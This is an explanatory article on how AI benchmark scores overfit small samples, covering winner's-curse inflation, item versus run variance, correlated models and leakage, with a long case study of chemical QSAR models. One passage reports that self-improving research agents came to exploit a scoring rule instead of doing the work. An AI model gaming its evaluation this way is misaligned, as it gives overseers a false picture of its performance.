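# Overfitting in small-sample AI evaluation scores and failure on held-out cases

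## What does it mean to overfit an evaluation score?

Overfitting is the mistake of matching the cases at hand so closely that the match does not carry over to new ones. The term comes from statistics, where it describes an equation that fits the random variation in its data. It also applies to evaluations of AI systems, because most of them rely on samples. Researchers give a system a fixed set of tasks (a benchmark) and use the percentage it completes successfully to estimate how it will do on other tasks. If the set is small, or if somebody has used it to pick the best of many versions of the system, the percentage can be high for reasons that don't apply to tasks outside the set.

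In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested language models that other teams had trained to do mathematics. One of them, LIMR, was made by applying reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) to a base model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), LIMR scored 30.7 percent and its base model 20.7, a gain of ten points, or three problems. The gain disappeared on the harder 2025 edition, where LIMR scored 7.8 percent and the base model 8.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models and called it overfitting. LIMR still led by 76.5 percent to 64.3 on MATH500, a larger and easier set, so the training did have some benefit.

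### Signal, noise and held-out cases

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) splits any observed score X into two parts, X = T + E. T is the true score, the average the AI model would reach over hypothetical repetitions of the measurement. E is the error, which moves this particular measurement above or below T. To overfit is to treat some of E as if it belonged to T. What counts as error depends on what one imagines repeating. An *item* is a single task or question in a benchmark. A lucky set of items counts as part of T if every repetition uses the same 30 items with fresh answers, but as part of E if each repetition uses 30 fresh items.

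*In-sample fit* is how closely a model matches the cases used to fit it. A *held-out case* is one that nobody used to fit the model or to choose it over other models. People tend to forget that a set of items is no longer held out once someone has used scores on it to pick the best of several versions.

For a statistical model, such as an equation that predicts one score from another, two numbers usually express the fit. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how nearly two sets of numbers lie on a straight line. R² compares the model's errors with the errors of always guessing the average:

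R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is an actual score, ŷᵢ the prediction for it, and ȳ the mean of the actual scores. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. For a least-squares line with one predictor, R² on the fitting data equals r squared. On held-out cases the two can differ widely. If every prediction is exactly 20 points too high, r is still 1, but R² can be negative, which means that predicting ȳ for every case would have been more accurate. R² on the fitting data also never falls when an analyst adds another predictor, even a useless one, and with as many predictors as cases it can reach 1 on pure noise.

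Cross-validation creates something like held-out cases from existing data. The analyst splits the cases into parts, fits the model on all parts but one, predicts the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has been predicted. When each part is a single case, this is called *leave-one-out* cross-validation. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used this method when building shortened benchmarks for computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. For each agent, it picked a subset of tasks using only the other agents' results, then compared the left-out agent's score on the subset with its score on the full benchmark.

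All of this is *internal validation*, since the cases come from the data at hand. *External validation* tests the model on cases that were not used to build or choose it.

### Three things that overfit

The most familiar example is an AI system that somebody has chosen or tuned on a test. The sample is then the test's items, and a new case is another item of the same kind. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's real performance as its average score over a whole population of tasks, of which the benchmark is a finite draw. Selection can raise the score on the draw without changing the population average, even if nobody trains on the answers. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that got lucky on these items, and more rounds of testing create more chances for a lucky score. If each round's results shape the next round's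 candidates, the candidates also come to depend on the items, which breaks an assumption of standard corrections for multiple testing.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested for overfitting by adding new tasks after a first phase of optimization. One optimizer, GEPA, showed strong gains in the first phase but weak or negative transfer afterwards. By contrast, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports no indication that its agents had overfitted the grade used to select them.

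A statistical model that predicts scores can overfit even if nobody has tuned an AI system at all. Its sample is usually the *panel*, the set of AI models whose scores went into the analysis, and a new case is an AI model from outside the panel. Cross-validation lowers the risk without removing it. Aggarwal and colleagues settled on their method of picking tasks after multiple iterations of leave-one-out testing. No agent's results went into the subset that they tested it on, but every agent's results helped to decide which method won. The winning method's error on those agents may therefore look smaller than it would on an agent from outside the panel. (Nested cross-validation, which repeats the choosing inside every split, exists for this reason.)

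The choice of which cases to hold out also matters a great deal. Truong and Koyejo arrange evaluation data as a table with AI models in the rows and items in the columns. The analyst can hide random cells, whole rows, whole columns, or every AI model released after some date. With random cells hidden, the prediction models in their book typically reach an AUC of 92 to 97 percent, which is the chance that a randomly picked success received a higher prediction than a randomly picked failure. This is the easy version of the test, because for nearly every hidden cell, the fitting data still contain the same AI model on other items and the same item with other AI models. To support a claim about unfamiliar AI models, the analyst needs to hold out whole rows, or split by date if the claim is about next year's models.

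A general claim can also overfit. Its sample is the set of things it generalizes over, usually AI models or ways of training them. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting while supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) generalizes better. Their comparison table lists six supervised models, all under one base model, Qwen2.5 7B. One of the six, OpenThinker2, did worse than its predecessor on benchmarks missing from its developers' announcement, and two of the reinforcement-learning models, DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero, did well throughout. The conclusion may be correct, but the table doesn't test it on a new case, which would be supervised fine-tuning on a different base model.

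### Runs, items and AI models

Running each of 20 items 500 times gives ten thousand runs, which is plenty of data about those 20 items but little about any others.

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same AI model can pass an item once and fail it the next time. Repeated runs average this randomness away. They do nothing about which 20 items happened to land in the test. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of a score as

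Var = (σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N

for N items with R runs each. The term σ_b² is the variance between items in the AI model's chance of success, and μ_w is the average variance between runs on the same item. More runs shrink only the μ_w part. However large R becomes, σ_b²/N stays where it was, and only new items reduce it. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives the same split.

Suppose an AI model succeeds half the time on average, and the correlation between runs on the same item is 0.74, the median that Zhou and colleagues measured. With one run on each of 20 items, the standard error (the typical distance between the observed score and the true score over all such items) is about 11 points. With 500 runs on each item, it is still 9.6 points. An analyst who treated the 10,000 runs as independent would report a standard error of 0.5 points, which is too small by a factor of nineteen.

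The measured figures come from 16 AI models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. Zhou and colleagues estimate that endless repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14 percent for the median AI model, and by 23 percent at most. There was little randomness to average out, because in about 80 percent of cases an AI model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. The study used a low-randomness setting and a benchmark with few problems of middling difficulty, and repetition would help more under other conditions. If someone cares only about these 99 problems, the differences between problems are not an error, and repeated runs are the right way to reduce the error that remains.

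LIMR's score on the 2024 examination had a margin of ±3.2 points over ten runs. This margin measures how much the score varies when LIMR answers the same 30 problems again, so it can't show how LIMR would score on the 2025 problems.

The same argument applies to the choice of models. Suppose researchers test eight AI models on 5,000 items to draw conclusions about AI models in general. Each score has a standard error of at most 0.7 points from the choice of items, so the scores are precise, but the sample is still only eight models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes this imbalance in benchmarks where a language model grades the answers. Its estimates of measurement error rest on tens of thousands of degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of information), whereas the variance between systems has only the number of systems minus one, which is seven for eight models. If abilities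 follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval for the real spread between models then runs from about two thirds of the observed spread to twice the observed spread, and another 5,000 items would barely narrow it.

Even eight may be too many. Nine of the AI models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested descend from a single parent, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Nine is a fair count if the question is about training that parent, but the effective number is probably much closer to one if the question is about reinforcement learning in general.

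### Other causes of the same drop

A score can fall on new cases for at least three reasons other than overfitting, and the original and new scores alone are not enough to identify the cause.

Leakage occurs when test items or their answers end up in the training data. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the public test material of the HELM Lite benchmark, leaving out one of its component tests each time. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, several versions scored above 99 percent, against 80.4 for GPT-4o, the best model listed. Another version scored 13.49, presumably the one whose training had left NarrativeQA out. Both leakage and overfitting lead to failure on fresh items, but leakage doesn't need a small sample. It inflates a score on ten thousand items as much as on thirty,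 while the error from selection shrinks as the number of items grows, for a given amount of searching.

The border between the two is blurry. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out that an AI model can learn a benchmark's statistical regularities from similar examples without memorising any answers. It compares this to coaching for IQ tests, which raises scores on the practised test but makes those scores worse predictors of performance on other tasks.

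A shift in the kind of task differs from overfitting because the original score may have been accurate for the original tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) studied harnesses, the prompts and program code that surround a language model and turn it into an agent. It tested a harness optimized for text classification on datasets of a different kind. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose slightly on two of them, but the share solved at least once in 64 attempts fell below the unoptimized baseline on every dataset. Testing on fresh items of the original kind can distinguish a shift from overfitting, because only an overfitted score would fall on those items too.

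Some of this applies to the AIME case. The 2025 problems were harder, and the base model, which had none of LIMR's extra training, scored 12 points lower on them than on the 2024 problems. LIMR scored 23 points lower. Comparing LIMR with its base model removes much of the effect of difficulty, though not all, because an AI model that solves only two or three of 30 problems has little room to show a real gain. Overfitting could plausibly explain the remaining 11 points, but the scores alone don't rule out leaked 2024 problems.

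Finally, a test can measure the wrong thing. Its scores may hold up on any number of new items but fail to predict performance on the job the test was supposed to represent. Truong and Koyejo warn that a benchmark with a reliability of 0.95, meaning that scores on its items rise and fall together very consistently across AI models, might be reliably measuring leaked training data. Adding items would only make that measurement more precise. The self-improving research agents in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* are a milder example. Their gains carried over to new tasks, but their tendency to exploit a scoring rule instead of doing the work had changed, which was found only through a separate test on programming tasks outside the selection benchmark.

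## Why can few cases produce a strong fit by chance?

When cases are few, noise alone can produce a high R², a significant correlation, or a winning score well above the winner's true performance. Simple formulas give the size of each effect, and they are easiest to follow with invented data that contain only noise.

### Fitting an equation to noise

Imagine ten AI models with scores on a safety test, and an analyst who tries to explain the scores with three predictors. In this invented case a random-number generator supplied all the numbers, so no predictor has any real connection with safety. Least squares, which picks the equation with the smallest sum of squared errors, will still find some fit. For n cases and k noise predictors, the average result is

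expected R² = k / (n − 1)

With ten AI models, three noise predictors give an average R² of 0.33 and eight give 0.89.

The formula comes from counting the independent ways the scores can vary. Ten scores have only nine, because their deviations from the average must add up to zero. Each predictor lets the equation match the scores in one of those nine ways. Noise tends to be spread evenly across them, so each predictor explains a ninth of the variation on average. With 100 AI models, the same three predictors would explain only about 3 percent.

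Individual results vary widely around these averages. If the noise follows a bell curve, one in twenty of the three-predictor equations has an R² above 0.70. If the predictors follow a bell curve too, a three-predictor equation's squared error on a new AI model averages 1.6 times that of guessing the mean of the ten scores. A seven-predictor equation fits the ten scores more closely on average, but its squared error on a new model averages eight times that of guessing the mean.

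A standard correction is adjusted R², which equals 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1) and averages zero on pure noise. It works if k includes every predictor the analyst tried, but k often includes only those in the final equation.

### Predictors searched and predictors reported

Suppose the analyst chooses one predictor from fifty, all of them independent noise. The usual 5 percent test passes one noise predictor in twenty on average. With ten AI models, a predictor passes if its correlation with the scores is at least 0.63 in either direction. (With seven, the number of models behind one safety finding, the threshold is 0.75.) The chance that at least one of the fifty passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, and on average 2.5 pass. With ten models, the strongest predictor typically has a correlation of about 0.74, or an R² of 0.55.

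The analyst then publishes an equation with one predictor. A careful reader calculates that one noise predictor should explain about 11 percent of the variation, sees that this one explains 55 percent, and concludes that the relation is real. The formula is right, but its k should reflect the fifty predictors searched, and the analyst reported only one. Nobody can recover the number searched from the final equation, and corrections for multiple tests need it too. Chemists who screened long lists of molecular features had to run simulations to find out how much the search affected their results.

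Ten candidate predictors and five safety scores make fifty correlations, which is not a large search. Dropping an odd-looking AI model, taking logarithms or splitting a benchmark into subsets adds more, and an analyst can do all of this in good faith. An analyst who picks the best three-predictor equation from fifty candidate predictors has chosen among 19,600 equations.

A larger panel weakens the correlations that arise by chance, but does not reduce the chance that one will pass. With 100 AI models, the probability that at least one of the fifty passes is still 92 percent, because the threshold drops to about 0.20. The strongest chance correlation is typically around 0.25, which accounts for 6 percent of the variation, too little for most people to build a theory on.

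Real predictors are seldom independent. Scores on fifty benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so the search has fewer separate chances to find a strong fit by luck, and the 92 percent figure is too high. But when one benchmark correlates with safety by luck, closely related benchmarks do too, and their agreement can look like confirmation.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) faced this kind of dependence in *Is Capability a Liability?*, which argues that more capable language models make worse forecasts of quantities that grow quickly and may then reverse. One of their tests used six types of question about a simulated strategy game. Capability correlated negatively with accuracy on the four types where declines were common, and positively on the other two. In the main text, they give this exact pattern a probability of 1 in 64, which would be right for six independent coin tosses. They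 note in the appendix that the true probability is higher because all six types concern the same game worlds. They sorted the question types using game statistics before looking at any of the six correlations, so they did not choose the grouping to fit the results.

### Choosing the best of ten

Selection can also inflate a single score. Suppose ten systems each have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and each is tested on its own 50 items. The standard error of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest score should be about 80 percent. On new items, that system should score about 70 percent. Each score is unbiased on its own, so the ten-point error comes entirely from selecting the highest one.

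The ten systems could also be ten prompts for one AI model. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate two questions that people confuse in this situation: which candidate did best on the items used for the search, and how well the whole process of searching and then deploying the result would do on fresh data. In the invented example, 80 percent is the best candidate's score on the search items, and 70 percent is how well the whole process would do on fresh data.

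The ten-point figure is large partly because the systems were equally good, so only luck separated their scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two models on 500 items and varied the gap between their true accuracies. With true accuracies of 50.0 and 50.5 percent, the winning score was too high by 1.2 points on average, and the worse model won 43 percent of the time. With accuracies of 50 and 60 percent, the inflation was less than 0.01 points.

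Xu and colleagues estimate that the top score on each of 14 public benchmarks is too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two benchmarks with only 50 items have the largest estimates, 3.07 and 3.86. As a check, they repeatedly split each benchmark's items in half at random, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The leader's two scores differed by 2.4 points on average across the benchmarks. This gap is roughly 1.4 times too large for a full benchmark, because scores on half the items are noisier.

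These errors are well short of ten points. More items explain part of the difference, and shared items explain another part. Real systems usually take the same test, so a lucky draw of easy items lifts all of them together and doesn't help any one of them to win. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two systems, the winner's expected advantage becomes

1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

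In the invented example, a ρ of 0.5 lowers the expected winning score from 80 percent to 77, and a ρ of 0.8 lowers it to about 74. The scores still share the same luck, and each keeps its standard error of 6.5 points. A higher ρ therefore makes the ranking more trustworthy, but not the level of the scores.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) applied this idea to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that showed little overfitting after almost a decade of reuse. One of its calculations assumes that each classifier has an error rate of 24.4 percent and that any two are both right or both wrong on at least 85 percent of images. If their errors were independent, that share would be 63 percent. Agreement of 85 percent corresponds to a ρ of about 0.59, which would cut the ten-point advantage to about six points.

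Something similar probably happens on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The top score in Xu and colleagues' data was 79.2 percent, with a standard error of 1.8 points, and their method could not clearly separate the first 13 entries. If those entries were equally good and had independent errors, the top score would have been about three points too high, but the estimated excess was only 0.9 points. The errors were probably not independent, because three of the top seven entries ran on the same AI model, Claude 4.5 Opus, and presumably failed many of the same tasks. The 13 entries are also unlikely to be exactly equal in ability.

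### Why related AI models count as fewer

Correlated errors make it safer to pick a winner from a panel, but they make the panel worse as evidence about AI models in general. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average. For n cases with the same correlation ρ between every pair, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten AI models with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2. Closely related models, such as the nine derived from one DeepSeek-R1 model, probably have a high ρ. In a hypothetical panel of two unrelated families of five models, with a ρ of 0.8 within each family, the ten models would count as 10 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 2.4, independent ones.

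Measured correlations can be this high even between models from different developers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For averaging forecasts, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives the usual correlation between human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

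*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave 15 models questions that required rough numerical estimates. A few items with extreme answers inflated the average correlation between the models' errors to 0.83. Methods that limit the influence of those items put it at about 0.65, which makes the 15 models equivalent to roughly one and a half independent ones. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. This complicates the advice to count families, since 15 models from 15 families might not have provided much more independent evidence. The problem may also be growing, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, beyond what their accuracy alone would explain.

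All these figures concern answers to questions. An equation fitted across AI models has a different effective sample size, which depends on whether related models tend to fall on the same side of the fitted line. One check is to count related models as one and recompute the result. In Merrill and colleagues' strategy-game test of 28 models, the rank correlation between capability and forecast accuracy was −0.42. Two of the 28 names referred to the same Mistral model, and another pair differed only in a reasoning setting. Keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release lineages changed the correlation to −0.68, and keeping only the least capable changed it to −0.55.

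So the duplicates did not create the result and, if anything, weakened it. But the evidence is thin at the developer level. With one model from each of seven developers, the correlation was −0.54, and chance would produce one at least that strong about 22 percent of the time. Among five Anthropic models on a subset of the questions, the correlation was −0.82, but pairing capability and accuracy at random would produce one at least that strong 13 percent of the time.

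### One extreme AI model

In a small sample, one case can produce the entire correlation. For example, if nine hypothetical AI models each score 40, 50 or 60 on coding and on safety, with one model for every combination, the correlation between the two scores is exactly zero. Adding a tenth model that scores 90 on both raises the correlation to 0.71, which is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

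This happens because the formula multiplies each model's distance from the average on one score by its distance on the other, then adds the products, so a model far from both averages dominates the sum. Statisticians call such a model an *influential case*. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, would be 0.29 here. Removing each model in turn and recalculating the correlation would expose the problem.

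The tenth model may be the first strong system in the panel, and coding and safety scores may really rise together among strong systems. But that one model would be the only evidence for this, no matter how many items it answered.

Less extreme cases can also be influential, and several related models can act together as one influential case. On historical US measles outbreaks, Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of −0.40 between capability and the accuracy of forecasts 16 weeks ahead. Without the three Mistral entries it was −0.20, which chance could easily produce. These entries combined modest capability with some of the best forecasts in the panel, and two of them were the same model under different names. The correlation stayed negative whichever developer Merrill and colleagues left out, so its direction looks fairly solid, but its size depends a good deal on which models were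 in the panel.

### More items or more AI models?

| Source of error | More items | More independent AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in which items the test contains | Shrinks | No change in any one model's score |
| Inflation of the winner's score | Shrinks | Grows, with more candidates to choose from |
| A judge's leniency towards particular AI models | No change; needs more judges | No change in any one model's score |
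| Chance correlation across the panel | No change if the true scores are unrelated | Shrinks |
| Influence of one extreme AI model | No change if its true scores are extreme | Usually shrinks |

The errors that shrink with more items do so in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items, so Xu and colleagues advise benchmark designers that halving the winner's inflation takes about four times as many items. From their figures for SWE-bench Verified, they calculate that reducing it to half a point would take roughly 2,500 tasks.

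More items can also be the wrong purchase altogether. Truong and Koyejo give a formula for the error variance when judges, human or automated, grade each answer:

σ²_error = σ²_mi / n_i + σ²_mj / n_j + σ²_res / (n_i × n_j)

Here n_i is the number of items and n_j the number of judges. The first term reflects items that are unusually hard for a particular AI model, the second reflects judges who are unusually harsh on a particular AI model, and the third is everything left over. In one of their simulations, the three variances are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, against a variance of 1 for real differences between AI models. With one judge and 50 items, real differences make up 76 percent of the variance in scores. Increasing the number of items to 500 raises this to only 77 percent, while keeping the original 50 items and adding two judges raises it to 90 percent.

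The formula describes the error in each AI model's score, so it has no term for the number of models. A correlation across the panel has a separate error, which does depend on that number. If two abilities are truly unrelated, their correlation in a panel of n independent models varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), even if every score is perfectly accurate. For ten models, this standard deviation is 0.33.

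Noise in test scores weakens the observed correlation, and adding items reduces that noise. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both tests have a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation will be around 0.56, and longer tests would bring it closer to 0.8. But longer tests would not show whether the correlation holds for models that weren't tested. A correlation of 0.6 across ten AI models has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, and with forty independent models the interval narrows to between 0.35 and 0.77.

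Merrill and colleagues' strategy-game result uses about 9,240 forecasts, but its confidence interval is wide, from −0.72 to −0.02, because only 28 models made the forecasts. The interval is probably still too narrow, since the researchers calculated it by resampling all 28 models, including duplicates, as if they were independent.

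## How did chemical models with good fits fail on new compounds?

Medicinal chemists have worked with small samples and long lists of possible predictors since the 1960s. Making and testing a compound takes time, so a data set often has only 20 or 30 compounds, while a computer can calculate hundreds of numerical features for each. Many equations fitted to such data passed the usual statistical tests but predicted poorly for the next compounds.

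### From a compound to a predicted activity

A *descriptor model* predicts how strongly a compound acts, such as how well it kills a parasite, from *descriptors*, which are numbers that describe its structure. Chemists call these models QSAR, for quantitative structure-activity relationship. *QSAR Modeling* (Cherkasov, Muratov and colleagues, 2014) traces the modern practice to a 1962 paper by Corwin Hansch and colleagues on plant growth regulators. Hansch's main descriptor was log P, which measures how much more readily a compound dissolves in octanol, an oily liquid, than in water.

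To build a model, a chemist makes a series of related compounds and measures the concentration C that each one needs to produce some effect. The usual measure of activity is log(1/C), which is higher for more potent compounds. Software calculates each compound's descriptors, and regression finds the weights that best reproduce the measured activities. The chemist can then predict a new compound's activity from its descriptors before making it.

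One much-studied data set has 31 relatives of the antibiotic antimycin, which David Selwood and colleagues tested against filarial worms, a kind of parasite. Kubinyi, in *Validation and Predictivity of QSAR Models*, gives this equation for it:

log(1/C) = −0.0000749 × MOFI_Y + 0.584 × log P + 1.514 × SUM_F − 2.501

MOFI_Y is a moment of inertia, which reflects the molecule's size and shape, and SUM_F adds up constants for the electronic effects of its side groups. If log P rises by one unit and nothing else changes, the predicted log(1/C) rises by 0.584, so about a quarter of the concentration should be enough. The equation has an R² of 0.72 on the 31 compounds.

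### Equations fitted to random numbers

*Chance correlations in structure-activity studies using multiple regression analysis* (Topliss and Costello, 1972) used random numbers to show how easily regression finds a good fit by luck. *Chance factors in studies of quantitative structure-activity relationships* (Topliss and Edwards, 1979) repeated the exercise for many combinations of compounds and descriptors. It used stepwise regression, which repeatedly adds the descriptor that most improves the fit. High R² values were common under some conditions, although chance correlation was less frequent overall than an earlier study had reported. Topliss and Edwards also re-examined some published equations and concluded that they were less significant than originally thought.

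Their main advice was to count all the descriptors screened, which chemists have not always done. A common rule is to have at least five compounds per descriptor, and people usually apply it only to the descriptors in the final equation. The antimycin equation meets the rule, with ten compounds per descriptor, but its three descriptors were chosen from a list of 53, which is more than the number of compounds.

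Kubinyi's simulations show how much such a search can produce from nothing. He compared equations by their F value,

F = R²(n − k − 1) / (k(1 − R²))

for n compounds and k descriptors, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra descriptors. He replaced the real descriptors of the 31 compounds with random numbers, looked for the best equation with up to four of them, and did this 1,000 times. With 30 random descriptors to choose from, the best F value was at least 13.0 in 5 percent of searches. With 80 to choose from, the corresponding value was 18.1. For an equation with three descriptors, these F values mean an R² of 0.59 and 0.67.

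Real searches can be far larger. A list of 53 descriptors allows 23,426 equations with three descriptors, and a list of 1,500 allows about 560 million. Kubinyi's slides, *Variable Selection and Model Validation*, describe a specialist who loads 1,500 descriptors, finds an equation that uses a few of them and meets all the statistical criteria, and publishes it with a chemist and a biologist.

### What happened with the Selwood data

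The antimycin data became a standard test for methods of choosing descriptors. Earlier researchers had used shortcuts to search the 53 candidate descriptors. Kubinyi calculated all 317,682 equations with up to four descriptors and chose the one with the highest F value, 23.27, which was the equation above.

He then checked whether the search could have found such an equation by luck. He shuffled the activities among the compounds and searched all 317,682 equations again. Shuffling breaks any real link between structure and activity but leaves the descriptors unchanged. In 1,000 shuffles, only 5 percent of the winning equations had an F above 12.3, and 1 percent had an F above 16.0. The real equation's F was well above both values, so some of its fit almost certainly reflects a real relation.

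Repeating the search after each shuffle is essential. When Kubinyi kept the three chosen descriptors and recalculated only their weights, the 5 percent threshold dropped to 6.6, about half the correct value. A weaker equation with an F of 10 would then have looked highly significant, even though a search through noise can easily produce a higher F. *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) likewise defines the test as using the original pool of descriptors and the original procedure.

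To test predictions on held-out compounds, Kubinyi picked 21 of the 31 compounds at random, searched for the best equation on those, and used it to predict the other ten. He repeated this 1,000 times. On the 21 training compounds, about 75 percent of the best equations scored above 0.6 in leave-one-out cross-validation, and about 90 percent scored above 0.5. On the ten held-out compounds, only 1.6 percent of them had an R² above 0.6, and 6 percent had one above 0.5. About 44 percent did better than guessing the average.

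(Kubinyi also counts 56 equations that did well on both measures. This can't be right for a threshold of 0.6 on the held-out compounds, because only 16 equations passed it. It would fit a threshold of about 0.5.)

Kubinyi's slides suggest how an equation could clearly beat the shuffled data and still be no use for prediction. They list the ten best three-descriptor equations for all 31 compounds. Nine of the ten contain log P, but the other two descriptors vary. The second-best equation replaces the moment of inertia and SUM_F with surface area and an index of chemical reactivity, and its F value of 23.04 is almost the same as that of the best equation. Removing ten compounds could easily change which equation ranks first. So the shuffling test probably detected a real effect of log P, and perhaps of molecular size, without showing that the search had found the right descriptors to combine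 with log P.

This result applies to equations built from 21 compounds, and an equation built from all 31 might be somewhat better. An R² calculated on ten compounds is also very noisy, since one badly predicted compound can lower it sharply. But if the equations were generally good, noise alone would not make more than half of them score worse than guessing the average.

### Why a high q² was not enough

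Chemists write the leave-one-out score as q² (or Q²):

q² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷ₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

This is the R² formula applied to activities, where ŷ₍ᵢ₎ is the prediction for compound i from a model fitted without that compound. Many chemists took a value above 0.5 as proof that a model could predict.

Golbraikh and Tropsha (2002), in *Beware of q2!*, tested this belief on several data sets. Their models used the k-nearest-neighbours method, which predicts a compound's activity from the activities of the k most similar compounds. In none of the data sets did they find any correlation between a model's q² on the training compounds and its accuracy on separate test compounds. Others had already found the same for models based on molecules' three-dimensional shape. Golbraikh and Tropsha concluded that a high q² is necessary for good prediction but not sufficient, and that only external validation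 can establish a reliable model. (Whether that holds for very small data sets is disputed.)

One cause of the inflated q² in Kubinyi's study is that each compound had already helped to choose the descriptors before it was left out. The number of equations he calculated shows this. He reports 1.9 billion, which is the total for six sizes of training set, 1,000 random splits for each size and 317,682 equations per split. Repeating the search for every left-out compound would have taken more than twenty times as many. The q² values therefore tested whether the weights were stable, but not the choice of descriptors, where most of the overfitting probably happened.

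A set of 31 steroids shows another reason why q² and test accuracy can part company. The model has a single descriptor, the presence or absence of one particular double bond, and predicts how strongly a steroid binds to a protein in the blood. No long search was involved in using it. Kubinyi compared two ways of splitting the compounds:

| Training compounds | Test compounds | q² | R² on test compounds |
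|---|---|---|---|
| 1–21 | 22–31 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 1–12 and 23–31 | 13–22 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

Compound 31 does not fit the pattern. The first split puts it in the test set, so q² looks good and the test result looks poor. The second split puts it in the training set, and the reverse happens. When all the compounds come from one small set, each outlier must go into either the training set or the test set, which tends to make one result worse and the other better. Part of the lack of correlation between q² and test accuracy may therefore come from the splitting itself.

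The second split also counts against the claim that a high q² is necessary, since its model had a q² below 0.5 but predicted the test compounds very well. If q² doesn't correlate with test accuracy, it's hard to see why anyone should require a high value. The claim makes more sense if it applies only to models with a q² near zero, which are rarely reliable.

Kubinyi recommends removing real outliers, judged by how much their structure differs from the other compounds'. This is safer than removing whichever compounds the model predicts badly, which would make almost any model look good. Removing structural outliers also narrows the claim, because the model no longer covers compounds like number 31.

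### Smaller training sets, unstable signs

Four published data sets, with 75, 56, 50 and 15 training cases, show how the usual checks perform as samples get smaller. The three larger sets did reasonably well in every check, including cross-validation that left out many cases at once and tests with shuffled activities. The set of 15 contained compounds that block an enzyme involved in inflammation. Its three-descriptor equation had an R² of 0.89 and a q² of 0.80, and a version fitted to 13 of the compounds predicted the other two to within 5 percent. But more than 40 percent of the equations fitted to random activities had a q² that was statistically indistinguishable from that of the real equation.

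These data sets differ in chemistry as well as size, so cutting down the larger sets is a better way to test the effect of size. With one set cut from 50 compounds to 15, the equation still had a q² of 0.78 and predicted two held-out compounds well, but it failed the shuffling test. Cutting the set of 75 compounds to 15 lowered q² from 0.77 to 0.07. Two compounds are too few for a strong test, but with only 15 compounds there is little room to hold out more.

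Kiralj and Ferreira (2010), in *Is your QSAR/QSPR descriptor real or trash?*, checked 50 published models, with 227 descriptors between them, for another symptom, inconsistent signs. They compared the sign of each descriptor's correlation with activity in the full data, the training compounds and, where there were enough, the test compounds. They also compared it with the sign of the descriptor's weight in the equation. If a descriptor correlates positively with activity but has a negative weight, a chemist who reads the equation as an explanation won't know whether to increase or reduce it. Only 18 of the 50 models had consistent signs throughout, although 169 of the 227 descriptors did.

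A reversed sign, where a descriptor that correlates positively with activity gets a negative weight, can be correct. Suppose two descriptors have correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 with activity, and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. If all three variables are on a standard scale, least squares gives the first descriptor a weight of about +1.37 and the second a weight of about −0.63. The second weight is negative because it measures what the second descriptor adds once the first is known. With plenty of compounds, this effect can be real and useful. With 20 compounds, the weights depend heavily on small differences between two nearly identical descriptors, and a few new compounds can reverse them. The equation may still predict well for compounds in which the two descriptors rise and fall together, but fail badly for a compound in which they don't.

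The same caution applies to a descriptor that doesn't clearly correlate with activity on its own. Kiralj and Ferreira recommend using statistical tests to choose descriptors before validating a model, but Kubinyi's slides list it as a common mistake to remove variables that are significant only in combination with others.

### Does partial least squares solve the problem?

Partial least squares combines all the descriptors into a few weighted sums, called components, instead of picking individual descriptors. It chooses components that vary together with activity, then fits the activities to them. *The Probability of Chance Correlation Using Partial Least Squares (PLS)* (1993) measured how often this method finds a strong relation in random numbers, and found far fewer chance correlations than with stepwise regression.

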